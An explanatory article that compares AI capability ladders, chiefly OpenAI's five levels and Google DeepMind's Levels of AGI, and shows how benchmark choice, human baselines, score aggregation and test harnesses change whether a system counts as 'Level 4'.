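# Levels of AI capability and how to judge a claim of "Level 4"

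## What capability levels are, and what "Level 4" means

A capability level is a step on a scale of how advanced an AI system is. AI companies and researchers have drawn up several of these scales since 2023, both to report progress and to decide which safety problems to prepare for. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a five-level scale that runs from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organization. Its Level 4, "Innovators", is AI that can aid in or produce inventions and discoveries. Researchers at Google DeepMind have a scale that compares AI systems with skilled adults, and its Level 4, "Virtuoso", is AI that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of them. Because OpenAI's Level 4 describes a kind of work and Google DeepMind's describes a standard of performance, a system can reach one without reaching the other.

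### The basic terms

Both ladders grew out of a long argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). People still disagree about the definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, requires only about the ability of the median person on most cognitive tasks. A system could easily meet this second definition and fall well short of OpenAI's.

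A narrow system does one well-defined task. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, plays only Go. A general system, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, does a wide range of tasks, though seldom all equally well. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. For example, the chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays about as well as a competent adult but were poor at mathematics.

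"Agent" is a looser word. It usually means an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as running programs or using websites, whereas a chatbot only answers. *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of the research by Lassiter and Bent (2026), found no standard definition. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stresses that they direct their own processes and use of tools. Researchers use the word both for programs that merely call a tool and for programs that pursue a long objective alone. This ambiguity affects OpenAI's ladder, whose Level 3 is called "Agents".

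A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks supply much of the evidence in arguments about levels, but their scores depend on the software around the model as well as the model itself. ARC-AGI-3, for example, measures how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar, abstract environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it in September 2026 with software that OpenAI had built around the model, and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. The benchmark's organizers added that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI, because closed puzzles lack the open-endedness of the real world.

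Mathematics has a stricter kind of evidence in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the communities that maintain Lean and its library Mathlib verified the proof, as Zvi Mowshowitz described in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean certifies that the proof establishes the statement as someone typed it in, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the problem mathematicians meant. That work can lag behind the proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that 42% had complete Lean certificates but that no one had yet matched the formal statements to the originals.

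### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI executives presented the company's capability levels to staff at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024. Bloomberg reported on them two days later in *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024), by Rachel Metz with Shirin Ghaffary, which TechCentral reprinted in full. Executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the levels and considered them a work in progress that could change. They planned to collect comments from employees, investors and the board. At the meeting, they placed the company at Level 1 and "on the cusp" of Level 2.

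The five levels are Chatbots, Reasoners, Agents, Innovators and Organizations. Each came with a short description, but none of the descriptions includes a test or a score. The descriptions also differ from one account to the next, which matters because people now argue over whether a system has met them.

Descriptions of Level 4, "Innovators", differ greatly. The OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced describes Innovators as "AI that can aid in invention", wording that Axios listed in *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*. Goldman's (2024) Fortune article, *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, used the same phrase. Bloomberg's reporters, in their own text, described AI that can "come up with new innovations". The technology news site The Decoder, drawing on Bloomberg, wrote that Innovators "can make new inventions".

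Aiding in invention is a much easier requirement to meet than coming up with an innovation. A system can aid in invention even if a person chooses the problem, has the main idea and throws away the system's bad suggestions. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein, would arguably qualify, since biologists use its predictions in their own discoveries. A good search engine might also qualify if the requirement is taken literally. To come up with an innovation, a system has to supply the new thing itself. AlphaFold has a far weaker case for meeting that requirement because it answers a question that a biologist has already posed.

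The weaker wording is better sourced, because it comes from OpenAI's document, while the stronger versions are journalists' paraphrases. Anyone who holds OpenAI to "new innovations" is relying on Bloomberg's summary. Still, OpenAI has not clearly settled on the weaker meaning. Its later text, *AI progress and recommendations*, describes systems that discover new knowledge "either autonomously, or by making people more effective", which includes both readings of Level 4 without indicating which should count.

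None of the wordings requires discoveries in more than one field. A system that invented only new battery materials, or proved only theorems, would satisfy each of them as written. It is reasonable to infer that OpenAI intended breadth, because it presented the levels as a way to track progress towards software that outperforms humans, and the levels below Innovators describe fairly general abilities. But a judge who requires discoveries in several fields is adding a condition to OpenAI's published wording.

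The document's short phrases and Bloomberg's longer descriptions also differ for the lower levels, so they could put the same system on different levels. The document defines Level 2 as "human-level problem-solving". Bloomberg is more exact and says a Reasoner does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no access to tools. Level 3 in the document is "systems that can take actions", which would include a program that books one restaurant table. Bloomberg says Agents can spend several days taking actions for a user.

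AGI does not appear on the ladder, as Goldman pointed out at the time. She asked whether OpenAI would declare AGI at Level 4, Level 5 or a further level it had not announced. The Decoder equated OpenAI's charter definition of AGI with Level 5, but that was the site's own reading. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a looser answer in a January 2025 Bloomberg interview, summarized by PYMNTS in *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold*. He said "you can find people that would call each of those AGI", and he hoped the levels would give a more specific picture of progress than a yes-or-no question could.

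By then OpenAI had drafted a fuller account, a paper titled "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". It did not publish the paper, by some accounts because a definition of AGI could affect its contract with Microsoft. WIRED described a version dated September 2024. In that version, a Level 1 system uses language fluently and does a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner could. A Level 2 system can do more demanding tasks, including some that would take a trained expert an hour. The paper declined to define AGI, much as Altman would a few months later.

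These definitions would have changed the ladder more than their wording suggests. "Conversational language" describes a way of interacting, but evaluators could test for a beginner's performance by giving beginners the same tasks. They could also time an hour of expert work. The doctorate standard in Bloomberg's report is different, because a person with a doctorate may need five minutes for one problem and a month for the next. So even within OpenAI's ladder, a system could be a Reasoner under one definition of Level 2 and not under the other.

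### Google DeepMind's levels

The Google DeepMind ladder is older and more explicit. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets it out after comparing nine existing ideas of AGI, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter. The ladder rates systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it, so consciousness and human-like thinking play no part. Physical skills add to a system's generality but are not required. A system gets credit for a job it can do even if the law keeps it out of the workplace.

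The scale has five levels of performance above "No AI". An Emerging system performs as well as an unskilled human or somewhat better. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th, and a Virtuoso system the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms all humans. "Skilled" means having the skill being tested, so for writing in English, the comparison is with adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system at the 99th percentile writes at least as well as about 99 in 100 of them.

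A percentile can change a lot depending on the comparison group. Burnell and colleagues, in their later plan for measuring progress towards AGI, also use percentiles, but they propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most such adults do not play Go, so a decent club player might be near the 99th percentile of that sample but far below it among skilled players. To interpret a percentile in a claim about Level 4, a reader needs to know which group it refers to.

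The second dimension is generality, which is how wide a range of tasks the system can perform at a given level. Each performance level has a narrow category, for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general category, for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Level 4 therefore has two ratings. "Virtuoso Narrow AI" means 99th-percentile performance on a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "Virtuoso AGI" means the same performance on most cognitive tasks.

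Morris and colleagues do not specify how many tasks count as "most". They expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%, since people too are generally intelligent without being good at everything. A system's level can depend on that share. Suppose a system reaches the 99th percentile on 70% of the tasks in some agreed set and the 60th percentile on the rest. If the rule requires 90% of tasks, the system is only Level 2, because it reaches the 90th percentile needed for Level 3 on just 70% of them. If the rule requires 70%, the same results make it Level 4. Morris and colleagues also did not supply the set of tasks. They described what a suitable benchmark would need and left it for others to build.

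In 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its competitors Level 1, "Emerging AGI", and judged that no general system had gone higher. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel restated the scheme in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and noted that it still put the systems of about 2024 at Level 1. A general rating is the minimum level a system reaches on most tasks, so the system may perform better than its rating on some of them. Some 2023 chatbots, for example, were Competent at simple coding but Emerging overall.

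Morris and colleagues first called Level 4 "Virtuoso" and now call it "Exceptional", which they think describes the level better. The threshold is the 99th percentile under either name. Both names are still in use. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the table with "Virtuoso", while Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan Google DeepMind's safety research around "Exceptional AGI (Level 4)".

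Morris and colleagues find that most definitions of AGI fit Level 2, "Competent AGI", and that OpenAI's charter definition fits Level 4 better. Genewein and colleagues explicitly adopt Level 2 as their definition, although they describe it as median human ability and drop the word "skilled". An announcement of AGI can therefore refer to at least two levels.

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy, the amount of a task that the AI does without human direction, on a separate scale. It runs from 0 to 5: no AI, then AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and an agent. Axios wrote in 2024 that neither OpenAI's levels nor Google DeepMind's mentioned autonomous AI, which was wrong about Google DeepMind's paper. The paper separates autonomy from capability because greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people decide how much to allow. They may restrict a very capable system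 for safety or because they enjoy doing the work themselves. OpenAI's levels combine the two, with problem-solving at Level 2 and taking actions at Level 3, and critics have questioned whether the steps come in that order.

The autonomy scale also has a Level 4, "AI as an Expert", at which the AI drives the work and a human gives guidance or does subtasks. Morris and colleagues give the example of using AI to advance scientific discovery. This level is easy to confuse with both their Virtuoso level and OpenAI's Innovators, and it resembles Innovators more than Virtuoso does.

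### The two ladders compared

The table gives OpenAI's levels in the short wording used in the company's document. It lists Google DeepMind's levels with the narrow systems that Morris and colleagues placed at those levels in 2023.

| Level | OpenAI | Google DeepMind: performance | Narrow examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No AI | Calculator software |
| 1 | Chatbots: AI with conversational language | Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems |
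| 2 | Reasoners: human-level problem-solving | Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3 | Agents: systems that can take actions | Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4 | Innovators: AI that can aid in invention | Virtuoso, now Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5 | Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization | Superhuman: outperforms all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero |

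The rows do not line up in meaning. Nothing about taking actions requires 90th-percentile skill, and a 90th-percentile translator need not take any actions.

AlphaGo shows how much ratings on the two scales can differ. Morris and colleagues rate it Level 4 in the narrow column because it plays Go at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled players. It has no obvious place on OpenAI's scale. It cannot hold a conversation, so it does not meet the description of Level 1, and if a system has to pass the lower levels first, it cannot reach a higher one. AlphaGo also hardly fits OpenAI's Level 4, "Innovator". It found moves that surprised professional players and changed how they play, but "invention" is a stretch for a strong new move in a board game, and AlphaGo could not have aided an invention anywhere else.

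AlphaGo's Level 4 (Virtuoso) rating on Google DeepMind's ladder is approximate. Genewein and colleagues call AlphaGo superhuman in its single domain, which sounds like Level 5, and Morris and colleagues warn that their placing of examples is rough. AlphaGo plainly lacks generality at either level, so being a Virtuoso at Go does not make it Virtuoso AGI.

A system can also reach OpenAI's Level 4 while ranking lower on Google DeepMind's ladder. Suppose a language model performs at about the 80th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks and proposes a new catalyst that works. It would have a good claim to OpenAI's Level 4 under any of the reported wordings. On Google DeepMind's ladder, it would be a Level 2 general system because it performs above the 50th percentile on most tasks but below the 90th. The invention wouldn't change that rating, since it doesn't improve the model's performance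 on other tasks, such as translation or tax law.

### Other scales with a "4"

The best-known levels are those for driving automation, and Morris and colleagues modeled their own on them. On the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, a Level 4 car drives itself without a human standing ready to take over, but only under set conditions, such as within a mapped part of a city. The number describes how much of the driving the car does. Morris and colleagues would class even a Level 5 car, which could drive anywhere, as only a narrow system at Level 4 or 5 on their own scale.

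Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, are modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. They link a model's dangerous capabilities to the containment and deployment measures it needs. Because ASLs concern risk and safeguards, a model could be very good at designing batteries without moving up the scale.

Some later scales put AGI at 4. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines AAI-4 as "Full AGI". Below it are AAI-3, "Baby AGI", and AAI-2, which requires a system to keep improving itself for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. Invention is not the test for AAI-4, and an OpenAI Innovator that never improved itself would not reach AAI-2.

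## Choosing the criteria for a level

Google DeepMind's ladder has exact-looking thresholds, but an evaluator can't use them without first choosing the tasks, the people who will set the human standard and a rule for combining many results into one level. OpenAI's ladder leaves even more undecided because its descriptions contain no numbers. With either ladder, the evaluator also has to decide whether to test a model alone or with its software and tools, and whose verdict will count. Any of these choices can change a system's level even when the system stays the same.

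### What to measure

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring cognitive faculties, the broad mental abilities that psychologists study in people. They list ten, of which eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several basic faculties.

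The protocol has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. The tasks should range from easy to very hard for people and come in several formats, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. Evaluators then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty, which gives a cognitive profile of ten percentiles.

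So far this is a plan. Burnell and colleagues published profiles of hypothetical systems, and they think existing benchmarks are too weak to produce reliable profiles of real ones. Good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests in other areas are public, so a high score may only mean that the model saw the answers in training.

Creativity is not among the ten faculties, although it seems essential to OpenAI's Level 4. Burnell and colleagues point out that researchers still disagree about what creativity is. A common view is that a creative output is new and of high quality, but quality depends on the field and the judge, especially when nobody has seen anything like the output before. One could also argue that novelty and quality are features of intelligent behavior in general. They therefore expect an objective creativity score to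 be hard to construct. Instead, they would test abilities that contribute to creativity, such as switching between ways of thinking, generating many distinct ideas, knowing a lot about the world and solving problems.

That is a sensible choice for a standardized test, which needs an answer key. But a perfect cognitive profile would not make a system an Innovator, because people can be quick, knowledgeable and flexible without ever discovering anything. Evidence for OpenAI's Level 4 has to come from particular discoveries, which specialists can check one at a time.

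Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, also measure ten abilities, but they add the results into one score. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results and that has shaped most modern intelligence tests. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 counts as AGI. They divide each domain's points among narrower abilities. General knowledge, for instance, has 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture.

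| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

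These scores are now old. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its machine scores from the original table. The 57% describes a model released in 2025, so citing it as the score of AI today would be a mistake.

The two lists of ten overlap only partly. Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics and literacy their own domains. They also score speed, which Burnell and colleagues would record alongside every faculty because it depends partly on hardware. Burnell and colleagues have separate faculties for attention, metacognition and social cognition, while Hendrycks and colleagues put theory of mind (working out what others think) under reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues do score one part of what people call creativity, because their retrieval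 tests include quickly producing many ideas or alternative solutions.

Their score also has a low ceiling in some domains. The mathematics tests stop at calculus, and GPT-5 had full marks in 2025, so a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10 points as GPT-5. This suits a definition of AGI that uses an educated adult as the standard, but it makes the score nearly useless for judging Level 4 on either ladder. A score of 100 doesn't require the ability to do research, and a system could do excellent research with a score of 60.

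Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give breadth a scale of its own. They grade AI agents separately on autonomy, on their effect on their surroundings, on the complexity of their goals and on generality. The generality scale starts at G.0, for a system with no ability in any domain, and has five grades above that:

- G.1: one task, such as a single game
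- G.2: a set of closely related tasks, such as board games
- G.3: several domains that call for different abilities, such as language and logic
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5: all human cognitive domains

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at G.1 and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3. Google DeepMind's ladder has only a narrow and a general category, so these grades distinguish systems that would share a category on the ladder. But the grades have no percentiles or tests. An agent has to "operate successfully" in a domain, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not say how well it must perform. Their G.4 could be used to define the "most" in "most cognitive tasks" as a bare majority, which would be looser than the very high share that Morris and colleagues expected.

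Someone who cares mainly about agents might choose entirely different criteria. Lassiter and Bent organize tests of agents around interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behavior, and coherence over time. A system could do well on all of these while knowing little history or mathematics.

### Which people to compare with

Burnell and colleagues choose a sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education because they want to cover the full range of human ability and to predict how a system will do in real situations. Many of these situations require knowledge that people acquire by adulthood and through schooling.

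For a Level 4 claim, this sample sets a lower standard than "99th percentile" suggests. In a country with 50 million such adults, half a million are at or above the 99th percentile in any one faculty, and few of them have made a scientific discovery. For specialist work, the ladder's comparison with skilled adults sets a much higher standard.

The 99th percentile is also hard to estimate accurately. A sample of 500 people has only about five above it, so one or two unusually talented or bored participants can shift the threshold. Burnell and colleagues would want to further scrutinize even a system that reached the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, because no practical sample contains the whole range of human ability. They note that beating the best person in the sample would be a somewhat stronger test, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

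Hendrycks and colleagues avoid percentiles, but their "well-educated adult" is an idealized figure. They explain that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested area, which takes more than a college degree. Many real graduates would presumably score lower, so anyone who reads "well-educated adult" as "typical graduate" will underestimate what the definition requires.

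A human baseline depends on the test conditions as well as the people tested. Two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC benchmarks, scored 97% and 98%, while outside researchers tested paid online workers on the public tasks. Chollet and colleagues, who maintain the benchmarks, warn in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that differences in participants, motivation, time limits and interface make such results hard to compare. Boredom can lower people's scores on a long test but does not affect an AI system, so a careless human baseline will tend to overstate how well the system compares with people.

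### Combining the scores

Suppose a system reaches the 99th percentile in nine of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties but only the 30th in learning. It uses what it already knows very well but picks up new skills more slowly than most people. Burnell and colleagues do not convert profiles into levels, so an evaluator who wants to place the system on Google DeepMind's scale has to choose a rule for doing so. The scale's thresholds are the 50th percentile for Level 2, the 90th for Level 3 and the 99th for Level 4.

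| Rule | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Most faculties | 99 in nine of ten | 4 |
| Mean | 92.1 | 3 |
| Geometric mean | 87.9 | 2 |
| Minimum | 30 | 1 |

The same ten results produce every level from 1 to 4, depending on the criteria. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten numbers and takes the tenth root, is lower than the ordinary mean because the results are uneven.

"Most faculties" is closest to the ladder's wording, but the ladder refers to most cognitive *tasks*, and poor learning could spoil a system's work on a great many tasks. Burnell and colleagues, whose framework comes from the same company as the ladder, regard a system below the median in even one faculty as having a significant weakness that will probably cause trouble in some real situations. This system could therefore be at Level 4 on the ladder and still have a significant weakness under the framework.

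The mean of 92.1 is a doubtful compromise because percentiles are ranks, and equal steps in rank do not mean equal steps in ability. If scores follow a bell curve, moving from the 98th to the 99th percentile takes an improvement about eleven times as large as moving from the 50th to the 51st. An evaluator could instead convert each percentile to a position on the bell curve, average the positions and convert back. This would put the invented system at about the 98th percentile.

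The order of these steps can change the level. If the nine strong faculties rise to the 99.9th percentile and learning stays at the 30th, the mean percentile is 92.9, which is still Level 3. Averaging the positions on the bell curve instead gives the 99.7th percentile, which is Level 4.

A mean of 92.1 also does not imply that the system outperforms 92.1% of people overall. Few people are strong in everything, so an average that high is rarer than the number suggests. About one person in 38 million would average 92.1 or more if the ten faculties were independent in people, and about 8 in 100 would if they were perfectly correlated. Human abilities are correlated, but far from perfectly, so the true figure lies between these two, and finding it would require data from a real sample of people.

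The mean also depends on how the evaluator divides the mind into faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues count the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as separate domains. If an evaluator similarly split learning into two faculties and the system was at the 30th percentile in both, the mean would fall to 86.5 and the system would drop to Level 2, even though it was no worse at learning than before.

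A more basic objection is that an average lets strengths offset weaknesses. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, observes that a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage still gets 9 points for speed. Reynolds doubts that anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it retains nothing from one session to the next, and also criticizes Hendrycks and colleagues for testing systems only once. Repetition matters because the same model can give very different results when it repeats a complex task, as Burnell and colleagues note.

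Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept the point about averages. They warn that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They also describe how developers work around such gaps. For example, a model with a very large context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) can reread a whole project every time instead of remembering it. This takes a lot of computation and fails on work that builds up over weeks, but in a short test it can look like memory.

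Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter formula. He uses a family of averages, called generalized means, for *n* scores *s*:

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as *p* falls further it approaches the minimum, so lower values of *p* give more weight to the worst scores. Fourati averages the results for all *p* between −1 and 1. GPT-5 drops from 58% to 24% by this measure and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (His 58% is one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues published.)

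These lower numbers are less exact than they look. The geometric mean of any profile containing a zero is zero, and GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage. Fourati gets 16% for its geometric mean only because he replaces the zero with a tiny positive number, and a different replacement would give a different answer. He also argues that 24% is realistic because GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of hard visual puzzles, but the two percentages measure different things, so their closeness is weak evidence for the formula.

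Taking the minimum avoids this arithmetic and fits the idea that a general system should have no serious gaps. But it treats every gap as equally serious. A system that was poor only at perception, because it could not follow music, would be rated Level 1, which would badly mislead a company that wanted it for chemistry. The minimum also ignores progress outside the weakest faculty.

A floor for the weakest faculty combined with a high standard for the rest works better for a general rating. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* similarly combines a weighted geometric mean of ten scores with separate thresholds that a system must pass for each level. An evaluator of Level 4 (Virtuoso) might require the 99th percentile in nine faculties and at least the 50th in the last. The invented system would then fail until it learned as well as the median person. The exact floor would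 still be a judgment, but readers could see and dispute it.

### Testing the model or the whole system

A language model usually runs inside software, often called a harness, that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Results on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, show how much the harness can affect a model's performance.

A system taking ARC-AGI-3 has to work out the rules and the goal of each environment by trial and error. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for each level of a game as the number of actions a good human player needs divided by the number the system needs, squared. If the human needs 10 actions and the system needs 100, the system scores (10/100)², or 1%. The total score is the average across environments.

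*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a special test setup called a provider adapter. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to results from the benchmark's organizer, ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Two earlier OpenAI models also scored higher with a provider adapter than on the standard setup.

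| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ mainly in what the model can keep between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, a model carries forward the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter for GPT-6 Astra also preserved the model's reasoning, according to the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*.

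Because of the squaring, the gap between 70% and 100% may be smaller than it seems. A system that solved everything but used 19% more actions than the human standard on every level would score about 70%. So would a system that matched the human standard in 70% of the environments and scored zero in the rest. The total alone does not show which of these happened, and the difference matters a great deal for judging generality.

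The table does not support crediting GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% to the software alone, as Constantin (2026) does in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The software raised every model's score, but the newer models scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol under both kinds of setup. Sol reached only 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with settings that retained its reasoning and summarized older material.

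ARC Prize has argued that official scores should reflect the model's own performance because a future AGI should not need outside help with new tasks. Its co-founder, François Chollet, was later more specific in a response published in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out software that developers make for the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided the developer reports the settings and the cost. He acknowledges that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal.

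Burnell and colleagues go further and recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often do not disclose how their systems work, so outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest of the system, and a score for the model alone would not predict how the product performs. They admit that this is odd, because it resembles concluding that people become more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also invalidate a test, as when a system searches the internet during a test of historical knowledge and the result measures its searching rather than its memory. They think the people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools.

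The right setup depends on the claim. A company deciding whether to use a product needs results for that product with all its features turned on. A claim that one *model* is more capable than another needs the same setup for both, or at least settings that give neither an advantage. In either case, the rating applies to a named combination of model and software. "GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%" can mislead because it leaves out the software, and many people will use the model without that software.

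Even the right setup cannot guarantee construct validity, meaning that the test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 when the previous record was 7.8%, and ARC Prize attributed the jump to better reasoning. But Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of similar puzzles by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that kind of puzzle, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

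ASCII.jp reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 96% of the levels in ARC Prize's test in fewer actions than the median person who completed them, but ARC Prize cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Such scores also do not show that a model meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional work tasks.

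### Who judges

Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit tests and results, but Hendrycks and colleagues let anyone act as grader. They describe tasks with examples instead of fixing one dataset, so graders can use the best tests available at the time and the definition doesn't go out of date when models master a particular dataset. They expect different people to arrive at different scores. The drawback is that a company and its critics can publish conflicting "AGI scores" for the same model.

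Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examines definitions of AGI as candidates for a public standard. The paper belongs to design science, a kind of research that builds a tool or procedure and then evaluates it. It has six criteria, but only five receive a rating of low, partial or high:

- whether the definition supplies a usable test
- whether it requires breadth
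- whether it is explicit about autonomy
- whether it specifies the standard or comparison group
- whether its rules stay comparable over time

The sixth criterion is an unscored audit of who controls the definition. It records who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies a system, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rules.

Aguilera Briones sorts definitions into five families by what they measure and rates one example of each. Google DeepMind's levels get a high rating for breadth and for explicitness about autonomy, and a partial rating on the other three criteria. They lack a runnable set of tests and an established procedure for revising the levels or the benchmarks. The audit found no certifier apart from the researchers who wrote the levels, and no outside verification or appeal. Aguilera Briones also wants a fuller account of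 how percentiles map to levels. Google DeepMind does state the percentile for each level, but not how to get from many percentiles to one level, which is the same gap as in the invented example.

The March 2026 framework would fill some of these gaps. It specifies a comparison group and calls for outside audits, and Google DeepMind is working with academics on private tests. But the framework still has no rule for turning a profile into a level, and developers and critics have no one to appeal to.

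The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues gets better ratings, with high marks for its usable test, its breadth and its comparison group. The mark for the test seems generous. Aguilera Briones reasons that independent people can reproduce the results of standardized human tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues adapted those tests for machines and say they expect graders to differ. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions and rated them alone, and acknowledges that nobody has yet checked whether other raters would agree. The gaps in Google DeepMind's levels are easier to confirm, because Morris and colleagues left the benchmark for others to build.

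The paper also tests a common argument, that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the argument succeeds if performance on a chosen set of tasks is enough, but fails under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which also uses a well-educated adult as the benchmark but requires the full range of abilities. Someone has to choose which standard applies, since more test results will not settle it.

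Public arguments often skip this step. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived", referring to GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Huang had an obvious interest in the verdict, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, also criticizes Marcus for moving from the definition he co-wrote with Hendrycks to ten requirements he had set in a bet. Forrester considers several of those requirements closer to superintelligence.

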